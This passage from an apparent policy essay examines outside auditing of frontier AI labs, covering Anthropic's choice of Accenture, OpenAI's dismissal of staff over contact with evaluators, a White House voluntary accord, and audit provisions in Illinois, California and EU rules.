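Infobae also lists four conditions Anthropic thinks an outside evaluator should meet: expertise, financial and operational independence from the lab, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. The first evaluator Anthropic named, the consulting firm Accenture, fits the second condition badly. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already run a joint business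 group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab. Faculty may do excellent technical work, but a critical report could cost Accenture far more than the evaluation fee.

OpenAI was further behind. In October it said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI had just dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account.

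Outsiders can't tell who is right, and OpenAI is entitled to protect confidential information. But an embedded evaluator depends on employees who will mention a problem without being asked. If employees think they could be fired for talking, the evaluator will hear only what managers have approved. Before the first evaluator arrives, OpenAI could publish a rule on what staff may tell evaluators and promise not to punish anyone who follows it, which would protect both sides.

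### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on controlling their own risks. The accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by Formosa Deportiva. President Trump praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

The accord is useful mainly because it makes refusing an outside audit awkward. A company that signed and still has no auditor a year later will have to explain why to journalists and investors. A company that hired an undemanding auditor would be hard to catch, since "auditor or evaluator" could describe anyone from METR's six embedded staff to a consultant who reads the safety framework for a week. Tom's Guide notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they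 investigate and what the public learns. A lab could also carry on after a bad finding, because the voluntary scheme has no penalty for one.

### What the law adds

Legislators have begun to consider mandatory audits. Illinois' SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Major releases come about every 110 days, so about three would fall between audits, and an annual audit couldn't replace the extra reviews that Brundage and colleagues propose.

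California's legislature has considered two other approaches. The 2025 text of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries or property damage. A lab that failed would have lost that protection rather than paid a fine. Labs would have had a good reason to seek certification, but also to choose the most lenient certifier, so the plan would have depended on how closely the attorney general supervised the certifiers.

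Under the 2025 text of AB 1405, anyone carrying out AI audits required by state law would have had to register with the state, and the public could have reported misconduct by auditors. A state can use a register to exclude a dishonest auditor, but it would need something like re-checks or planted faults to learn whether an honest one can find a hidden fault.

The European Union's code of practice asks companies that sign it to have qualified outside evaluators test their most powerful models. There are exceptions, such as when a company searches for a suitable evaluator and can't find one. The company chooses the evaluators, who test models rather than audit the whole organisation. The code is voluntary, but following it is a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.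 A bad finding could contribute to a fine if the Commission learned of it and found that the company had broken the law.

These laws also affect what an auditor can check. Brundage and colleagues compared the EU code with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI. The EU code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. The state laws fully cover only information security, and don't address social harms such as emotional dependence. An auditor who tested a lab only against the state laws could pass it even if the lab ignored risks that the EU code covers.

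American state rules may not last. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Anthropic drafted a federal bill, later leaked, that would have overridden a significant part of state AI law. Although thezvi acknowledges that the draft had good provisions, he doubts that it would be better than passing nothing, because it would replace so much state law. A lab planning for an Illinois audit in 2028 can't be sure that the duty will still exist, but it can start keeping the decision records, test logs and lists of internal models that any competent auditor would ask for.
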